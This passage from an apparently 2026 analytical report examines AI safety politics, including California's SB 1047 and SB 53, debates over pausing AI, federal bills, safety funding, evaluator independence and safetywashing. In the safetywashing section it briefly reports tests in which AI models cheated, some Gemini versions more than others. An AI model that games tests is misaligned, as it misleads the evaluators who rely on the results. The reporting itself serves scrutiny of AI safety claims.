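That bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophic harm, follow a written safety plan, submit to yearly outside audits and be able to shut a model down. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked Wiener to limit the state's power to act before any harm occurred. After he accepted many of its changes, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it singled out the largest models, whether or not people used them in risky settings, and could give the public a false sense of security.

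Some campaigners concluded that moderation does not work. They argue that if companies fight a bill as mild as SB 1047, safety advocates gain nothing by asking politely and should make a pause thinkable instead. Supporters of moderation can point to SB 53, which Senator Wiener also wrote and the same governor signed a year later. It left out SB 1047's audits, shutdown requirement and duty of reasonable care, and Anthropic endorsed it.

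The two bills allow an unusually close comparison because so much else stayed the same, though two cases cannot settle the question. The comparison suggests that moderation helped SB 53 pass, but most of what Wiener gave up would have constrained a careless developer. The stronger 2024 bill may also have helped the 2025 bill pass. After vetoing the first, Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report recommended the kind of transparency that SB 53 requires. Having just rejected a stronger bill, he also had a reason to sign a weaker one.

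### The case against campaigning for a pause

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should not campaign for a pause. He was responding to a proposal from the American left, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the U.S. Senate in March. The bill would ban the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI.

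Leicht thinks AI has so far developed under fairly lucky conditions, with democracies controlling the supply of chips, several companies competing, and no large stock of idle chips that somebody could suddenly put to use. After a pause, development might resume under worse conditions. He also expects a pause to appeal to the radical wings of both parties but not to centrists. The coalition that could pass one would be angry about electricity bills, jobs and the power of technology companies, and would be satisfied with a purely American pause. Its law would probably lack the measures that people worried about extinction most need, such as export controls and limits on what companies do with models internally. He would rather start with transparency, then require outside audits, then add narrow measures for whatever danger remains.

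A published reply disputes nearly every step of Leicht's argument. It argues that a pause is meant to buy time to improve the situation, not to replace it with a random new one. It gives little weight to who controls the chips, because it holds that the race probably ends in extinction whoever leads it. It also accuses Leicht of assuming that politics will stay the same, when voters' concern about AI is growing faster than concern about any other issue, according to the polling firm Blue Rose Research. Finally, it predicts that American security officials would resist a pause that did not bind China, so the president would either veto it or negotiate an international one.

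Leicht accepted that he had not developed the idea of a pause as a fresh draw. In support of it, he argued that a pause would scare away investors and push determined people towards other ways of building advanced AI, including some designed to escape notice, and that the next attempt might depend less on a chip supply that democracies control. He found the prediction about security officials far too convenient, because it requires a movement strong enough to force a pause through Congress but too weak to stop those officials from delaying it while diplomats negotiate.

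The reply's best question is what Leicht would do if an audit found a model too dangerous to continue. Transparency and testing are useful partly because somebody might act on the results, and a plan with only those two steps gives nobody the power to act. Amodei's June proposal includes that power, but SB 53 does not.

Leicht's best argument is about coalitions, and there is some evidence for it. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) notes that Sanders and Steve Bannon had found common cause against data centres, which falls well short of agreement about superintelligence. However, the bill that Sanders and Casar announced in September covers development as well as release, and calls for international agreements and export controls. As written, it includes most of what Leicht expected a popular pause to leave out. It is unclear whether those provisions would survive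 the bargaining needed to pass it.

### Does an extreme wing help?

The reply also differs from Leicht on radical flanks, the more extreme parts of a movement. Leicht says a radical demand helps only when a moderate group is there to benefit, and that a badly designed pause would be harmful anyway. According to the reply, public demands for a pause will raise awareness of the danger and so build support for other safety measures.

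Sociologists have studied this in other movements. Herbert Haines found in 1984 that outside funding for moderate American civil rights organisations rose as more radical groups became prominent in the 1960s. In two online experiments published in 2022, Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg described animal rights and climate movements to 2,772 people. Participants supported a movement's moderate group more when its other group was radical, apparently because the moderates then looked more reasonable.

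The experiments are an imperfect guide to AI because the effect came from radical tactics, such as destroying property, and not from a radical agenda. Campaigners for a halt to AI mostly have a radical agenda but use ordinary tactics, such as petitions, marches and meetings with legislators. A closer comparison is Todd Schifeling and Andrew Hoffman's 2019 study of climate politics, which analysed newspaper articles and found that milder ideas such as a carbon tax received more attention as Bill McKibben's campaign to make investors sell their fossil fuel shares spread. But the United States still has no national carbon tax.

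One case from AI itself is suggestive. Within days of Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that his warnings had startled some lawmakers into paying attention. This helped a moderate bill that the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Republicans Ted Cruz and John Thune were still preparing. Gold's sources thought it was the only one with a chance of passing before 2027. The attack on Hugging Face had already alarmed Congress, so Coxon's warnings were only part of the reason. Even so, frightening language did not discredit the moderates, though some of them had feared it would.

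### Holding out for a better deal

Safety groups that wanted regulation, not a halt, faced a similar choice in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft bill. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) describes its provisions on transparency and audits. In return for these, the bill would preempt, or override, many state laws on AI development. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation would get $300 million over three years to oversee the rules, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*. The transparency and audit requirements would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them.

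Prominent safety groups rejected the draft because of preemption, and Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements against Trahan. Leicht, in *The Flood*, thinks they were betting that the offer would improve as the public grew more worried. They had also joined a broad alliance against preemption with labour unions, child safety groups and others, most of which would never trade state laws for rules about catastrophic risk. He considers this reasonable but damaging, because a politician who wants to try new ideas on AI safety may now expect an attack from the people who ought to welcome them.

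In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, a bill based on the draft. By October, advocates were using it to argue that Anthropic's draft was weak by comparison. That is awkward for the groups that had forcefully rejected the June version, though they could reply that an even weaker rival doesn't make the first bill good. By December the bet had neither succeeded nor clearly failed, because Congress had passed nothing.

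### What the companies lobbied for

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) made the fullest case against Anthropic's draft. The draft would let evaluators certify themselves, whereas the FRONTIER Act would require them to meet standards. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI expects self-certified evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. Under the draft, the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or define a safe model. To block a model, the department would have to make its own case to a federal judge, who would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluators.

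The judge would also have to weigh the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, pointed out that the draft did not require the judge to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He thinks the draft would probably make blocking a model harder than it is under existing law, because it would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending models over catastrophic risk. Hashim does think the draft's provisions on company security, escapes and automated research are better than the FRONTIER Act's.

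The draft is hard to reconcile with what Anthropic asked for in June. Amodei proposed that the government authorise and inspect private evaluators, who would follow set standards. On 10 June Anthropic urged Congress not to block state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law, according to The American Bazaar's *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* (2026).

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, said that the company had written up its published ideas as a bill because congressional offices asked what that would look like. He said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, and that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and would change. Mowshowitz replied in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that a draft circulated in Congress shows lawmakers what its author would settle for.

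Anthropic had some reason to be wary of officials' power. Hashim describes it as a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted, and Amodei had asked in June for protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. Judicial review of a decision to block a model would meet that concern without self-certified evaluators or a judge who considers only the downsides of blocking. Fear of this administration is also only part of the explanation, because Anthropic had tried to limit officials' power to act before harm occurs when it lobbied on SB 1047 under a different president.

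OpenAI has drawn a similar charge. Alex Bores complained that it was lobbying against proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts, Axios reported. At the time, the company was publicly asking for national safety requirements. Opposing state rules while Congress is passing nothing leaves no rule at all, even if a company honestly prefers one national rule to fifty local ones.

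Bores is not a neutral source, because he was at the centre of that year's most expensive fight over AI policy. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First, a group that backs candidates who favour safety rules. Its main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million on candidates who favour lighter regulation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026). The two sides' allies spent heavily for and against Bores in a New York congressional primary, which he lost to Micah Lasher, the favourite from the start. Leicht thinks politicians mostly learn from such contests to keep quiet about AI.

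Disagreements with Anthropic also put a Senate agreement between Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar on hold, according to Newsquawk (2026), which relayed a report by Punchbowl News. The company may have wanted a stronger bill, as most observers would have assumed before the October leak, or a weaker one.

### What the public wants

Polls consistently find that Americans would accept slower AI, though the size of the majority depends on the question. In July 2023, a YouGov poll for the AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, found that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. When Rethink Priorities, a research group, asked in spring 2023 about pausing some AI research, 51% were in favour and 25% against. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025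 poll, 64% opposed building superintelligence for now.

These answers are good evidence that a politician could support a slowdown without offending most voters, but not that voters would choose a candidate for that reason or still want a ban after hearing about its drawbacks. All four polls predate the attack on Hugging Face. Stanton reports that voters showed their unhappiness about AI in the November 2026 midterm elections, and that Democrats seem to be taking it seriously. But that unhappiness includes worries about jobs and data centres, which neither SB 53 nor a ban on superintelligence would do much about.

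### Washington and Paris

The Trump administration has resisted both programmes. In its spring 2026 legislative framework, it told Congress not to "create any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI" and to rely on existing agencies and industry-led standards, according to IAPP's *A View from DC*. Trump also wanted Congress to override state laws. The administration then became more willing to oversee frontier models, but through executive action. Leicht calls the result a "licensing regime by executive fiat", strict at times and almost absent at others. The White House also produced an Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says advocates something close to embedded evaluators across the industry.

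International agreement has not filled the gap. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and agreed to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Most of the promises cover things the signing companies say they already do.

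Three weeks later Amodei outlined a new federal law. It would require companies to assess their models' risks, have the models tested and audited, and allow embedded evaluators inside the company. It would also limit the speed of AI development, partly to rule out full recursive self-improvement. The proposal went much further than the draft that leaked in October, and further than anything Anthropic had asked Congress to pass. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reported that his proposals met a "chilly reception" outside the company.

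The Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump can veto bills until January 2029. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. A ban on superintelligence therefore has almost no chance unless Trump changes his mind, and a law with Amodei's speed limits has only a slightly better chance. A testing law with Republican sponsors has the best prospects, so the next two years will probably favour moderates, whether or not their measures are enough.

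## Funding, careers and independence

Organisations that work within AI development have far more money and jobs to offer than most campaigners for a halt. Even without bribery, this could make working within AI development a popular position whatever its merits. If funders mostly pay for research and testing, groups that do this work grow, train newcomers and supply the experts whom officials consult. People who conclude that AI development should stop may leave the field or never join it.

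### Who pays

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the main funder of AI safety nonprofits. Most of its money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The head of its AI grants reports in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* that it committed $168 million to AI safety in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects it to commit over $1 billion in 2026. That would be about half of the $2 billion that Coefficient Giving was on track to give to all causes that year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). In 2025, AI safety's share was about a third of a total that *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) puts at just over $1 billion.

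| Organisation | Main work | Money |
|---|---|---|
| **Resolution** | Alignment research | $160 million from Coefficient, its largest AI safety grant |
| **Redwood Research** | Technical safety research | More than $70 million from Coefficient over two years |
| **Epoch AI** | Data on AI progress | $68 million from Coefficient over three years |
| **MIRI** | Calling for a halt | Set out to raise $6 million at the end of 2025 |
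| **Future of Life Institute** | Calling for a halt, among other work | Cryptocurrency worth about $665 million from Vitalik Buterin in 2021 |

In August 2026 alone, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety, almost 60 times what MIRI had set out to raise. PauseAI, which relies heavily on volunteers, is even smaller than MIRI. But the Future of Life Institute, which also campaigns for a halt, is rich. Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $7.7 million in 2020, when MIRI still worked mainly on research.

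Safety organisations that work within AI development have more money than groups calling for a halt, but the difference in influence is smaller. Experiments on large models need engineers and a lot of computing power, while an open letter costs very little. The 2023 pause letter probably reached more people than any safety experiment that year. Funding affects careers more than influence, because a young researcher can find a well-paid job testing models much more easily than one campaigning against them.

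Governments spend less. In 2023 Britain gave an initial £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and the following year the US Congress provided up to $10 million for the American institute. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that government institutes have struggled to keep staff. Coefficient's own grants may add to the problem, since Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, used to be the British institute's chief scientist.

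### Charity that depends on share prices

Much of the future funding will probably come from AI companies. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion (Pollard 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*). Its seven founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares, a gift worth $112 billion at the listing price. The company also matches its employees' gifts of shares.

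In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic committed 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing price, to a new fund, subject to shareholders' approval. Its board can add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund cannot use its Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving.

In *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, Olson (2026) expects the Anthropic and OpenAI listings to create the world's largest charitable organisations. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that wealth from AI companies could add at least $37 billion a year to American giving. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would be slightly more than Coefficient gave the field in 2025.

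These gifts would be worth much less if governments stopped AI development. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations". An evaluator whose budget depends on Anthropic's share price would have a reason to hope that Anthropic does well, even if no donor told it what to write. The founders' pledge weakens their personal interest in growth, but it also lets them believe that every rise in the share price will save lives.

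Moskovitz's Facebook fortune paid for most of the work funded so far, so Stan's argument is stronger about the future than about the past. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research centre on philanthropy, that other donors provided over $200 million of Coefficient's giving in 2025. Moskovitz and Tuna were also early investors in Anthropic. A spokesperson said they had moved their stake to a nonprofit to avoid profiting personally, though the nonprofit still gains when the shares rise. Berger denies that Coefficient is "the Anthropic Foundation", but the organisation is openly preparing for new donors.

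### What counts as taking a company's money

METR takes no money from AI companies and says it also "cannot accept donations made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". This is stricter than its earlier rule. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, had written in an appeal for funds that METR would accept gifts from company staff if they were not senior decision-makers and their gifts made up less than half of its funding. Barnes also explained that METR needs so much money because it hires people who might otherwise work at frontier companies, so it has to compete with those companies' pay.

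METR makes extensive use of free access to companies' models. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that this is payment in kind, because the companies sell such access. Gyges also points to $10 million that METR received through a RAND programme funded by Coefficient, and suspects that Coefficient always meant the money for METR, but admits having no proof. Gyges's complaint about social ties is better supported, because METR itself has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to company employees and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

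Gyges concluded in September 2026 that METR could not meaningfully check Anthropic. Two months later METR reported that Anthropic had understated how fast it was moving, so METR's ties to Anthropic did not keep it from publishing an unwelcome finding. Those ties could still have softened findings that outsiders cannot compare with the evidence.

Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, one of its outside evaluators, raises a more conventional conflict of interest. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic pays for the work directly and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Accenture was already the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither existed yet. The arrangement is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's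 own condition that evaluators be financially independent. Accenture is large enough to survive without Anthropic, but it could lose a valuable partnership if it wrote a harsh report.

### A small world

Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, mapped the links between AI companies, charities and the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that wants companies to use "meaningfully independent" evaluators. He found that staff move freely among all three. The table lists some of the moves that he and others describe.

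| Person | Earlier positions | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| **Holden Karnofsky** | Co-founder of Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, from January 2025 |
| **Joe Carlsmith** | Open Philanthropy | Anthropic, from November 2025 |
| **Ajeya Cotra** | Open Philanthropy | METR |
| **Page Hedley** | OpenAI; a Georgetown research centre; Longview Philanthropy | Head of Guidelight, an evaluation group |
| **Geoffrey Irving** | OpenAI; Google DeepMind; UK AI Security Institute | Head of Resolution |

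Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. According to Justen's *A guide to the AI tribes*, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grants on AI governance, sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. Justen discloses that Coefficient funds the journalism centre where he works. Open Philanthropy also gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board.

Bak-Coleman asks how people would feel if oil companies' shareholders funded a charity that set up the companies' inspectors. He also applies METR's own test for a conflict of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. Many outsiders surely would trust it less. The oil comparison is less convincing about motives, since many of these people feared AI before they had any financial interest in it. His map also shows only that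 the ties exist, not whether they changed any findings.

Some overlap in staff between AI evaluators and developers is hard to avoid, because few people can assess a frontier model without having worked alongside people who build such models. Nuclear regulators have a similar problem, and the United States limits how many years an inspector can stay at one plant. AI evaluators could limit how long staff assess one company, or make them wait before they take a job at a company they have assessed.

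Shares can tie employees to a company more tightly than a salary does. When OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned. Altman returned within five days. Many employees liked him and thought the board had explained itself badly, but they had also been about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and his firing put that sale at risk.

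### How the field decides what it knows

In *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, Ahmed and colleagues (2024) studied the habits by which people worried about AI decide what they know. Sociologists call such habits an "epistemic culture". The researchers first traced how several communities came together through three ideas: AI safety, existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad) and effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good. They then examined how the community spreads its ideas through career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions.

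*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises findings that close-knit networks and shared jargon help a relatively small group have a large influence on policy. It also describes a risk that members will all come to think alike because they rely heavily on trust and reputation.

A funder can pay for the career advice that brings people into the field, the forum where they argue and the prizes for their essays. Prizes can also discourage conformity. In 2022 a fund backed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX offered up to $1.5 million for arguments that would greatly change its estimates of the danger from AI.

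Ahmed and colleagues chose not to study other communities, so they had no comparison group for traits such as sharing jargon and trusting people one knows, which are also found among physicists. Describing how a belief spreads does not show whether it is true, or how many people would have held it without the grants. *Epistemic Norms* proposes remedies but presents no new evidence. It recommends that researchers share their work publicly and disclose attempts to find faults in it, so that outsiders can challenge their claims.

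Later work suggests that the field remains fairly closed. Across more than 6,000 papers, researchers in AI safety and AI ethics mostly worked within their own fields, and the links between the two were fragile. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* argues that people worried about extinction built their own intellectual community outside the universities and may have lost some of academia's strengths as well as its drawbacks.

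The field is also hard to study from outside. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) draws on surveys and interviews with experts in AI safety and ethics, and discloses that three of its authors also do technical safety work. Their experience helps them understand the answers, but it also means that insiders are partly studying themselves.

### Safetywashing

Critics use "safetywashing" to mean presenting work as a safety effort when it mainly serves capability, sales or reputation. The best-known evidence comes from a 2024 study by Richard Ren, Steven Basart and colleagues, several of them at the Center for AI Safety. They collected many models' scores on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, and combined them into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They checked how closely each safety benchmark's ranking of the models matched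 their ranking by capability score.

Many safety benchmarks ranked AI models in nearly the same order as their general capability. One was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. A company could therefore train a larger model, get a better TruthfulQA score and report progress on safety without having done any safety work. Scores on tests of social bias had little connection with capability. More capable models were more dangerous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons.

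A benchmark that correlates highly with capability can still be useful, because a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better for its users. But researchers cannot tell from the score alone whether safety research caused the improvement. Ren and colleagues wanted researchers to report the correlation and to concentrate on problems that greater capability does not solve by itself.

The 2026 cheating tests meet this standard better, because a company's training methods seem to affect the results substantially. But in Gray Swan's tests, Google's Gemini 4 models cheated much less than Gemini 3.8 Flash, so capability may still explain part of the difference between models. To claim credit for its safety work, a company would have to compare models of similar capability.

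Whether a project counts as safetywashing also depends on what "safety" means. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that research belongs to AI safety if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. By that definition, research sincerely meant to reduce harm is safety work even if its main result is a more capable model. The benchmark study uses results as its criterion instead, which is more useful to donors because results are easier to measure than intentions.

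Donors can misjudge a group even when nobody lies, as some did with Epoch AI. OpenAI paid for a difficult mathematics benchmark that Epoch built, and in 2025 several of Epoch's researchers left to start a company that aims to automate work. Some donors felt misled because they had assumed that Epoch existed to reduce the risk of extinction, though Epoch had not claimed that purpose. Donors who wanted to slow AI had helped to train people who then tried to speed it up, although Epoch's data help people on both sides of the dispute.

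### Warnings from a company that sells shares

Andy Matuschak, a software designer and researcher, criticised Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* soon after it appeared in 2023. In a note titled *Anthropic*, he complained that the company had not discussed the incentives of its founders, funders, employees or the organisation itself. He expected all of them to face "enormous net incentives to accelerate", and thought Anthropic needed to explain at length why it would resist them. He also asked why other companies would pay attention to its safety research.

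The note quotes Oliver Habryka of Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, who thought the plan relied on trusting Anthropic's leaders. He felt only slightly better able to judge their character than that of FTX's leaders. Before collapsing, FTX had invested heavily in Anthropic. FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading donor to effective altruism and was later sentenced to 25 years in prison for fraud. Anthropic's leaders face no comparable accusation, but the case shows that the community's trust in its own members can be badly misplaced.

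Anthropic has since addressed incentives more directly. In Claude's constitution, it acknowledges that commercial success brings competitive pressure, and writes that it must be willing to give up that success when its mission requires. This partly answers Matuschak, who had asked what would make the company keep to such a statement of intent once doing so became expensive.

The question became more pressing in September 2026, when Anthropic called for a slowdown while preparing to sell shares. Olson (2026) writes in the Axios report *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely* that few people trust either the companies or the safety advocates who come from them. The investor Gavin Baker said that Amodei was surely sincere, but that his proposals "would be good for his business over the long-term". David Sacks, a White House adviser, called the push for regulation an attempt at regulatory capture,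 in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Sacks and the investor Bill Gurley pointed out that a slowdown could preserve the leading companies' advantage.

Some people also distrust the evaluators. Olson reports that many safety organisations employ former OpenAI and Anthropic staff, accept free use of models and take money from funders focused on extinction risk. OpenAI agreed to two METR assessments in November, although sceptics had thought METR's ties to Anthropic would make it unacceptable to competitors. Olson also expects that evaluators whom people see as truly independent will be hard to find, and cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's content decisions, as an example of tech self-regulation that has little power.

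The people who distrust the companies also have interests. Jensen Huang's Nvidia sells chips that would lose value in a slowdown. American businesses that use cheap Chinese models would suffer if an agreement restricted those models. Some people with ties to Washington told Axios that they were thinking of starting evaluation companies, and they could gain if officials decided METR was too close to Anthropic.

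Anthropic's founders were warning about AI before they started the company, years before any listing, which is evidence against the suspicion that it warns about AI in order to sell shares. A company preparing to list also has a legal reason to describe its risks, because shareholders can sue if it hides them. Regulatory capture is a more plausible charge, since a company can sincerely believe its warnings and still propose rules that benefit itself. Lawmakers can test that charge without judging anyone's character by asking whether a proposed rule would cost the leading company more than its smaller rivals.

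### Interests on every side

A person's stake in a conclusion matters when outsiders cannot see the evidence and have to trust that person's judgement. For example, METR's finding that Anthropic's research had sped up rests largely on evidence that Anthropic would not let METR publish, so readers have good reason to care who pays METR and where its staff used to work. But a stake in a conclusion does not make it false. If careful developers lower the risk by entering the field, they do so even if their founders become rich.

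Some employees have accepted large losses to speak freely. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, though he expected to lose shares that made up about 85% of his family's wealth. OpenAI later dropped the condition. More recently, Jacob Coxon acted on a similar belief by resigning from Anthropic. These cases show that some employees are sincere, but they are little evidence about the thousands who stay, who may be equally sincere and disagree.

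Groups that call for a halt also depend on donors, and alarming news helps them raise money and sell books. They share some donors with groups that work within AI development. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helped found the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large investment round and is the main donor behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported both MIRI and METR. His investment in AI has not kept him from funding critics of AI development.

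Financial incentives still favour working at a frontier company. A campaigner who changed sides could find a well-paid job at one, but a researcher who left to join PauseAI would take a large pay cut. Coefficient has made leaving easier by offering to fund company staff who want to start safety projects. But it is mainly looking for people to build new organisations, so someone who leaves to campaign for a halt may find much less support.

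### Sincere belief and convenient belief

People who hold a convenient belief are rarely lying. They usually accept weak evidence for it and demand strong evidence against it. It is therefore more useful to look at what they do when the belief works against their interests than to ask whether they are sincere.

One sign of independence is that people say in advance what would change their minds. If an Anthropic employee has written down grounds for quitting, others can check whether the employee acts on them. Anthropic's promise to stop if nobody can build AI safely would be much better evidence if the company specified how it would test for that. Coefficient could similarly publish what would persuade it to put substantial money into a campaign for a halt.

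Evaluators with different interests could also examine the same question. Anthropic pays Accenture but not METR, and both now assess the company. If they separately judged the same safety claims and Accenture was consistently more lenient, payment would be a likely reason. Differences in skill could also explain the gap, so adding a third evaluator with government funding would make the comparison more reliable.

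Anthropic's listing offers an unusually good chance to study whether owning shares affects how its staff judge AI risk. Pollard reports that many of its 5,300 employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Researchers could survey them anonymously before and after that date, asking how dangerous they think AI is and whether they would support a binding slowdown. If support rose mainly among those who sold, their shares had probably been influencing their judgement. The first survey is needed because people who sell early may already be the most worried.
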